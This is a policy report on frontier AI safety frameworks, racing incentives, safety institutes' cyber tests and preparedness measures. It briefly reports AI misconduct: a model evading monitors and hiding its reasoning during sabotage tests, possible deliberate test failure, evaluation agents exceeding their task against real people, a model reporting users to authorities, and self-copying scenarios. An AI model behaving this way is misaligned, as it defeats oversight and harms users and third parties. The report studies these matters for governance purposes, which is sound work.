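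The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI now monitors all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. It told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The superalignment pledge was also for 20%, but of a larger total. More importantly, the work can't run without the monitoring, so researchers don't have to compete with product teams for the computing power that monitoring needs.

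OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model. But Astra was also better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The drop in flags is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a model that could not conceal misbehavior.

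### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to weaken a safeguard if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that weakening the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other company's. This still lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI is. OpenAI could lower its protection almost to that company's level and still have the stronger safeguards, though it might not meet the condition about overall risk.

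Anthropic's current policy includes two promises to delay that apply only in certain competitive situations. If the company has a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless company, when a promise to delay would be hardest to keep.

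Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the first version, it proposed pausing development or deployment, or taking other protective steps, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether Google adopted them might depend on what other companies did. In September 2025, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of some models. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

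New laws require companies to have documents of this kind. OpenAI, for example, wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and EU rules. These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its framework altogether, but the company can still choose promises it expects to keep.

### Why a company that believes the warning may still race

Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 100. They get 50 each if they move at the same speed, but if one races while the other slows down to improve safety, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both do. A disaster would cost each company 200. The table shows the expected result for each, with company A first.

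| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 46, 46 | 8, 68 |
| A races | 68, 8 | 30, 30 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 30, although both would prefer 46. They agree on the chance of a disaster and may take it very seriously.

In this example, racing adds 30 to a company's income and four percentage points to the risk of disaster. Racing is profitable as long as a disaster would cost the company less than 750, because 4% of 750 is 30. If a disaster cost the rest of society 10,000, each decision to race would add 400 to society's expected loss. Making the company pay for more of the damage could change its choice. More evidence about the danger would do so only if it showed that racing adds much more to the risk.

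An established company protecting an old product, as Kodak protected film, has a reason to delay change that a start-up lacks, but competition pushes it to change. In an AI race, start-ups and established companies have equal reason to hurry, and competition discourages both from taking precautions. Moving safety staff into a separate unit would not help much, because the pressure comes from outside the company. Much of the damage from a disaster would also fall on people who have no say in whether companies take those precautions.

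Anthropic disputes the table's assumption that a company always makes the world safer by slowing down alone. If A pauses and a careless B takes the lead, the risk of disaster might be 12%, compared with 10% when both race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that a careful company at the front can lead others to act more responsibly. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

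Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into a race toward superintelligence as well as a race toward better safety. He believes even the best safety practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. The disagreement is partly about facts. The spread of safety frameworks from Anthropic to OpenAI and DeepMind supports Amodei, but nobody has measured how much Anthropic's models sped up the other companies.

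In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic did not follow. Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue, The Next Web reported. This is only a rough test of the table, because Anthropic's decision fits both the table and the company's own explanation. The two companies had also signed a joint letter urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. In the table, each company would gain from a rule that bound both.

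### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

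The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge whether the firings were justified without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company whose models can break into well-protected systems has good reasons to control sensitive details, but it also depends on researchers to tell it, and sometimes others, what is going wrong. Even if the firings were justified, they could have made the researchers' colleagues more reluctant to speak up.

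OpenAI and Anthropic have official channels for staff to report violations of their safety frameworks, and Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports. Those reports mostly go to people inside the company. The channels would do little for a researcher who is unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator.

### When companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model had improved in practice at finding them. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same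 class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up income it could have earned right away by holding the model back, but several things made the decision easier. The danger was immediate, and testers could demonstrate it by having the model attack software, whereas the biological evidence had stayed ambiguous for years. If criminals had used the model, the public would have known whom to blame. Selected organizations could still use it, and Anthropic had a general release ready about two months later. If its lead over rivals was even roughly seven months, it could wait those two months and still be ahead.

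Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their switch to new cryptography, which was easier still. Replacement standards had already been published, so each company could protect its own secrets whatever its rivals did, and it would lose few sales.

Anthropic's next delay was a harder test because, according to Amodei, it was not a response to a specific incident or concern (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). On November 30, 2026, he announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The first stage of training moved from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic had also held back some releases until it could improve the filters that detect misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week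 delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. That is a more tangible commitment than a percentage of computing power, although outsiders would need to know how long the employees stay in those roles. Blockbuster's investors had helped to reverse an expensive response, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise may have had another cause, because rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend.

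Critics were pressing Anthropic as well. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. This pressure may have contributed to the announcement, but other companies could respond to public pressure in the same way.

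Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It may want to start small because the idea is new. But if competition is the main obstacle, Anthropic should be willing to wait much longer once its rivals have to wait too.

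## Public safety institutes and independent evaluators

An organization that tests AI models but does not sell them is not racing competitors and would not lose sales by publishing bad news. Britain set up the first government institute of this kind in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the institute's aim as ensuring that Britain and the world were "not caught off guard" by progress in AI.

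### Budgets, staff and duties

AISI is part of Britain's science and technology department. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments, and researches ways to make AI safer. In mid-2026 it had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over four years, that would raise its annual budget by about 45%. But in November Anthropic announced that it was moving about as many staff to safety and security work as AISI had technical staff in mid-2026.

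The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency. Its budget is $10 million according to members of Congress in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), $11 million according to NIST, and $15 million according to the think tank IFP, which considers that too little for the center's tasks. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

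NIST planned to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, but it justified the increase as a way to speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors. Looking for danger is only part of the center's job. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name, the center leads unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks and also defends American companies against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

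Independent evaluators do similar work outside government. METR is a nonprofit that relies mainly on donations. Irregular is a private company that tests models' hacking abilities. Neither they nor the two government bodies can order a company to hand over a model, delay its release or fix a fault.

### The cyber tests of 2026

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The table shows how often models succeeded on three of them.

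| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a well-defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
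| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models beat it the first time AISI tried them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

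These results do not show that the models could break into any real company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the network was smaller than a real one and had no active security team, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and failed every time, so these advantages can't explain the difference between the models.

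After a model has completed a range, AISI can still use the range to compare models by speed and cost, and it expects to test other companies' models. But success on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% between one tested model and the next, so no intermediate result gave warning. The Last Ones gave more warning because AISI counted how many of its 32 steps each model finished. When AISI reported the first complete run in April, the next-best model was already averaging 16 steps.

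Evaluators can also include tasks that no current model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results at four levels of difficulty. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on "Easy" tasks and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones. Neither model solved an "Elite" task, so Irregular can still use that level to measure later models. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, so the levels may not reflect what AI finds difficult, and models could solve Elite tasks sooner than the name suggests.

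### Planning for tests that expire

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length has been doubling every few months, and recent models have exceeded the trend. Suppose it doubles every four months and a test takes five months to build. To be beyond models when it is ready, the test must use a task 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, times as long as the longest they can complete today. To stay unsolved for another seven months, it must use one 2^(12/4), or eight, times as long. Designers who aim only slightly beyond current models will therefore have an outdated test by the time they finish.

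Building faster would help, because a task built in two months would need to be only about five times as long as today's limit to stay useful for the same seven months. These figures are only a rough guide because, as AISI points out, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

Defenders also have limited time to act on the results. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the same gap holds, an open-weight model could match it between early January and early April 2027. AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1, so network owners would have between one and four months to prepare. AISI measured that gap on earlier models, so it may not hold for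 GPT-6 Astra, but it had been getting shorter.

### Whether urgent testing crowds out better tests

Safety institutes could fall into a capability trap, as factories do. Companies decide when to release models, and each release creates urgent testing work. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years or so, about one every three and a half weeks. A better test may take months to build, so managers who need results this week have a reason to postpone that work.

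The comparison with factories isn't exact, because a machine gets worse without maintenance, while an old test loses value as models improve. An institute that always protected the time for building tests could still fall behind if models improved fast enough. It would then need more staff or quicker ways to build tests, not just a better division of its existing staff's time.

AISI built several harder ranges after April while it continued to test new models, which counts against the idea that it is badly trapped. In August it disclosed that AI agents in a hacking evaluation had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and assigned several teams to improve its own security. It resumed most evaluations around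 October 1.

In this case, improvement work displaced testing, the reverse of a capability trap. But an accident forced the choice, much as a breakdown forces a factory to repair a machine. The teams working on security may also have had less time to build new tests.

There is weaker evidence that AISI was overstretched. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request to meet AISI was still unconfirmed after almost two months. AISI may have been busy, or just slow to answer.

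The capability trap remains a hypothesis about safety institutes without figures for how their staff divide their time. If it is correct, the hours AISI spends on new tests should fall around major model releases and not fully recover between them. CAISI is probably at greater risk because it has much less money than AISI and many of the same models to test.

### Testing with a company's permission

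In 2024 a committee of British MPs found that AISI could not get access to some developers' models before release, contrary to an agreement at an international summit the previous November. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee wanted the government to name any companies that had refused. Access has since improved without a law. According to Westminster Brief, a minister later told Parliament that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world working with all the frontier companies.

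A company that can withdraw access to its models can influence what an institute publishes without asking for changes. Suppose publishing a harsh finding is worth 10 units to the public. If the company retaliates, the institute loses the chance to test its next six models, and each test would have been worth 4 units. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10/24, or about 42%. Even an institute that cared only about public safety might therefore soften a report. A law guaranteeing access would remove that reason.

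AISI has published alarming results about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and continued to work with the companies. This record is only modest evidence of candor, because a finding that a model is exceptionally capable is also good publicity for it. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking when it launched the model. Publishing a finding that a named company's safeguards did not work would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

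AISI criticized the whole industry in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. But no single company had much reason to retaliate over such general criticism.

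AISI also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and several of its leaders used to work at OpenAI or DeepMind. Such ties are hard to avoid when so few people have the necessary skills. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is investing £100 million. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and the credits cost the companies less than their face value, but a government that relies on them may be more reluctant to offend the companies.

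Evaluators can examine open-weight models without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, but only after release. If evaluators wrote more freely about open models than closed ones, the public would get a distorted picture of which models were dangerous. Private evaluators also need people inside companies to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made others more careful about what they tell METR.

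A government can also stop its own institute from publishing. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) does not establish that the reports were true. If they were, laws guaranteeing access to companies' models would not solve the problem, because CAISI could test a model thoroughly and still be unable to warn the public.

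### Influence without authority

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. The government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since said he would consider requiring tests before release if needed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The cybersecurity bill before Parliament would give the powers to inspect AI companies to ministers.

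One argument for leaving AISI without such powers is that companies may show more to researchers who cannot punish them. Another is that deciding whether a risk is acceptable is arguably a job for elected politicians. But then someone else has to act quickly on AISI's findings. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched it a few days later, and the public saw AISI's results about two weeks after that. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but they were published too late to inform public debate about whether to release the model.

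AISI's findings have changed what some other organizations do. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results by warning that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC now considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC's advice was not new, but the agency wanted organizations to follow it faster. It had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so it did not have to spend time deciding whether to trust the test.

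The effect on the prime minister is harder to judge. AISI's letter to Burnham is dated November 29. The next day he told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI, a position set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His office published the letter about ten minutes after that statement. The timing suggests that officials planned the two together, so the letter may have supported a decision Burnham had already made. Even so, the public could read AISI's warning the day after its date, whereas the government took four years to publish the report on Exercise Cygnus.

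AISI also has direct access to decision-makers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser in mid-2026. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers are therefore unlikely to overlook a serious finding, but they can still decide not to act on it. Days after Burnham's warning, his business secretary rejected a British AI law.

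## Measures that could turn AI forecasts into action

A minister who receives an alarming test result can still put off deciding how to respond. Deciding on the response in advance makes delay harder. Organizations can also give preparation its own money, staff and deadlines, and keep plans ready for the aftermath of a disaster. Governments and companies have tried versions of most of these measures, with mixed results.

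### Actions agreed in advance

An if-then commitment names a measurable event and the action that will follow it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises tighter security, limits on release and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. People whose forecasts differ on when a model will reach this capability can still agree on the response.

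After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators adopted automatic triggers. They score the largest international banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Chatham House, 2026). AI companies, unlike banks, can rewrite their own thresholds, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

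In 2025 several AI developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind has promised to inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical level, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

AI companies choose different triggers for action. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared their triggers for hacking. OpenAI's triggers depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model could set off one company's trigger and not the other's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no hacking threshold. The company still restricted Claude Mythos Preview two months later, though no written promise required it to.

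### A worked example

Suppose Britain wanted a trigger for AI hacking. This invented rule uses a test like Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network:

1. AISI runs each leading model 12 times against a well-defended network, with the model's safeguards off. Six or more complete break-ins set off the trigger.
2. AISI's chief executive certifies the result within two days and has no power to waive it.
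3. The company must then wait 30 days before releasing the model. Meanwhile, the National Cyber Security Centre warns hospitals, power companies and other essential services.
4. A minister can shorten the wait only by publishing the reasons.

Given AISI's results for Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would have set off the trigger, but GPT-5.6 Sol would not have. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 13, 2026, so OpenAI would have had to wait until mid-December to release it, about a month later than it did.

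A model that breaks in only some of the time could get the wrong result by chance. One that succeeds in 30% of attempts would still set off the trigger in about 12% of tests, and one that succeeds in 70% would fail to set it off in about 4%. A company could exploit the second error by submitting ten nearly identical versions of a model. If the tests were independent, at least one version would avoid the trigger about a third of the time. The rule should therefore count similar versions as one model.

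The rule covers only public release, so the company could also use the model internally for months. A model that recognized the test might fail on purpose. AISI would also need a harder network ready by the time every new model could pass six break-ins.

Even an accurate result could be a poor guide to danger, because the simulated network has no security staff defending it. Anterola and colleagues would set thresholds by expected harm, which is the number of attacks in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success. With 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of success and damage of $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million. If AI doubled both the number of attacks and their chance of success, expected harm would rise by $30 million to $40 million.

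The harm AI adds to cybercrime is close to what a government cares about, but it is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. If AI increased the harm by 1%, the increase would be $5 billion based on the worldwide estimate and $166 million based on the FBI reports. A trigger set at $1 billion of added harm would therefore go off if the regulator used the worldwide estimate, but not if it used the FBI reports.

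### When the forecast behind a trigger is wrong

Fixed commitments can tie policy to a mistaken forecast. A trigger based on what a model can do doesn't require predicting when an ability will appear, but someone still has to predict which abilities will be dangerous. Anthropic's early trigger for models that could copy themselves turned out to be too strict. Mengesha warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 conference paper, that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while failures to trigger let harm build up unseen.

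*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a partial answer. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, which requires forecasts. It is easier to define what a government must be able to do in many possible futures. Britain has supplemented its risk ranking with a National Capabilities Assessment, which tests the government's ability to respond. A team that can restore a hospital's computers is useful whether an AI agent, a criminal or a careless software supplier caused the failure.

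This reply works much better for response teams than for restrictions. If the 30-day wait addresses no real danger, the company still loses a month of sales and its customers lose a month of use. An expiry date would limit that loss, but each renewal would give companies a chance to weaken the rule.

### Protected money and separate staff

Egan, Michaels and Withers make the most detailed American proposals in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They want the government to build situational awareness (knowing what new models can do), policy agility (changing rules quickly) and incident response (containing damage and learning from it).

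One proposal for situational awareness would give CAISI, the American AI testing center, $59.2 million a year. That is several times its current budget and about 0.05% of American private investment in AI in 2024.

A protected budget addresses resource rigidity, because staff no longer have to compete with more urgent work for money. OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power suggests that the budget should be a stated annual amount that outsiders can check. The budget also has to last, since in Lyneis and Sterman's simulation of maintenance at MIT, the gains faded when five years of extra money ended.

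Funding may not be enough to hire the right people. The best-paid job in the part of the federal budget that covered CAISI's predecessor paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

Testers also need companies to cooperate, and a company that reports problems can look worse than one that keeps quiet. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, in some tests, tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. In later tests, rival models sometimes did much the same. Egan and colleagues therefore want legal protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary access breaks down.

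Another proposal is to create a government group for AI and national security, separate from the existing council that promotes the use of AI within agencies. A separate group can be less bound by existing routines, but like the newspapers' online units, it could write good plans and still depend on others for money and authority.

The Cyber Response Group, which President Obama set up in 2016, is a precedent. It brings agencies together regularly, not just in emergencies. When hackers exploited software from SolarWinds in 2020, the government could quickly form a team to coordinate its response.

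### Deadlines, exercises and reviews

Deadlines counter the habit of postponing preparation, and bank supervisors used them effectively before 2000. The US government faced no comparable pressure to update its National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which it published in 2016 and did not substantially revise for eight years. A 2023 strategy called for an update and a draft appeared in late 2024, but there was still no final version in November 2025.

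Egan and colleagues propose quarterly reports to Congress on AI risks, what agencies are doing about them and what new powers the agencies need. Certain events would require a longer report, and the public would see unclassified versions. An agency could file every report and still do very little, so the reports would help only if members of Congress read them and asked questions.

Federal rules typically take two to three years to write. To save time, the CNAS report recommends that officials prepare policy playbooks listing the legal powers available for each kind of AI emergency. In 2024, for example, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect a flawed remote-access product within two days, but it could not give that order to most private companies or to military networks. Playbooks also go out of date when the law changes. Key parts of the Defense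 Production Act, which President Biden had used to demand reports from AI developers, lapsed about a month before the report appeared.

Exercises reveal gaps that are hard to see in a written plan. CISA ran two on AI in June and September 2024, the first with companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and used the results in guidance it published in January 2025. Britain did much less to follow up on Exercise Alice. But CISA's guidance covers voluntary information-sharing, and guidance is far cheaper to produce than spare capacity. To track a recommendation properly, the organizers would have to name someone responsible, set a deadline and repeat that part of the exercise to see whether the gap had closed.

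Real incidents can serve the same purpose if someone investigates them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry, examined a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email, and publicly blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". But the board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time, and it could not force companies to hand over information. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

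Egan and colleagues want a new board for AI incidents, with full-time members, the power to demand evidence, and legal protection for companies that cooperate. These measures would fix the first board's slowness but would not protect the new board from dismissal, so Congress would do better to establish it by law than to rely on a president's order.

### Who pays for the ability to respond

Mengesha argues that society will underfund its ability to respond to AI accidents, even if everyone wants it, because a few organizations pay the costs while the benefits are spread widely. Suppose a joint emergency drill costs one AI company 10 and benefits each of 20 organizations, including the company, by 2. The total benefit is 40, but the company would pay 10 to gain 2, so it does not hold the drill.

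Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a shared climate disaster by contributing enough money. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies do not know exactly where the danger lies either, or what their rivals would do in an emergency.

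Mengesha proposes a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in the registry what event would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital's plan that relies on a cloud service the provider's own plan would shut down.

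Companies with better plans could receive easier access to government contracts or publicly funded computing power. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger went off. These incentives would return some of the benefit of preparing to the companies that pay for it, but the bond would also encourage them to choose triggers that rarely go off. Mengesha acknowledges that the registry might create false confidence and that organizations might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Regular drills would expose some of these plans.

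### Whether preparation pays for itself

Underfunding would be less of a problem if preparation also made an organization more competitive. Jackson (2026) makes this argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of using the technology and thinks the winners will be the countries and firms that benefit most after subtracting the harm from those accidents.

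In his illustration, a runner-up that adopts advanced AI late, but has 5% lower costs from accidents, eventually overtakes the leader. Suppose AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 95 and the runner-up 90.25. The leader then gains 5 a year and the runner-up 9.75. If the runner-up starts five years late, its total gain catches up with the leader's a little over ten years after the leader began. But if accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, it would catch up 405 years after the leader began. The argument therefore depends on accident costs offsetting most of AI's benefit.

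Jackson also recommends measures that would be worthwhile even if accidents were far rarer than forecast. A person could keep some savings in an account that no AI agent can reach. Firms could limit how many orders an agent places in an hour, and infrastructure operators could keep a manual way of running their systems. A data center could set up a way to shut off one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off other customers. Whoever pays for one of these measures gets much of the benefit. But Jackson notes that accidents can spread from a careless firm to a careful one, which may discourage the careful firm from spending on them.

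The best-known evidence that preparation helps firms comes from a study of corporate foresight, the work firms do to anticipate changes in their markets. In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) invited 467 European multinationals to complete a survey in late 2008; 135 replied and 83 gave usable answers. They compared these answers with the firms' results in 2015.

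They gave each firm three scores from 1 to 4, for how well it noticed change, worked out what the change meant and tried out responses. A firm's overall score was the lowest of the three, so excellent forecasting could not make up for a failure to act. They also scored how much foresight the firm needed, based on how complex and changeable its market was. They called a firm "vigilant" if its overall score matched its need, "vulnerable" if it fell one level short, "in danger" if it fell further short and "neurotic" if it had more foresight than it needed.

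In *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, a summary from Aarhus University, Schrøder (2018) reports that vigilant firms were 33% more profitable than average and grew 200% faster. The underlying figures, from a presentation by Rohrbeck (2018), are less dramatic. Vigilant firms' profitability was 16%, against 12% for all firms, and their stock market value grew by 75% over seven years, against 25%. The other three groups, including firms with more foresight than they needed, had below-average profitability of 9% or 10%.

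This correlation is encouraging, but it does not show that foresight caused the better results. The study measured the level of profit in 2015, so firms that were already doing well in 2008 could have had both higher profits and more money for foresight. Good managers might also have both raised profits and invested in foresight. Growth in market value is a poor measure because share prices were collapsing during the survey, and some of the later growth was recovery.

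The groups were also small. Schrøder says that the researchers followed 70 companies and that one in five prepared strategically, which would be about 14 firms. One or two very successful firms could noticeably raise the average of such a group. The researchers also chose firms that already practiced foresight, so they could not compare them with firms that did not. Rohrbeck and Kum compared each firm with others in its industry, which removes some differences, but they acknowledge that rivals' actions and changes in the economy can obscure the effect of foresight over several years.

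### Plans for the aftermath of a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding international rules on AI only after a crisis. They warn that the opportunity to adopt such rules would be short, because attention fades and opponents regroup. They want governments to draft treaties now, give safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and define in advance which events would activate emergency powers. They also want courts and the public to be able to check how officials use those powers.

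One precedent for drafting measures in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had written a full draft years before other governments were willing to agree. No sudden disaster preceded the agreement, so it shows the value of having a draft ready more than the value of a crisis.

The paper's three main cases suggest that a crisis alone is not enough to produce international agreement. The 2008 financial crisis led to lasting international rules because it hit all the major economies at once and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganized its cyber defenses in response, but little changed internationally. COVID-19 killed millions of people but produced no strong international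 system for handling the next such emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that agreement is most likely when the cause is clear and the harm falls evenly on the major powers. An AI accident that mainly hurt either the United States or China might not meet the second condition.

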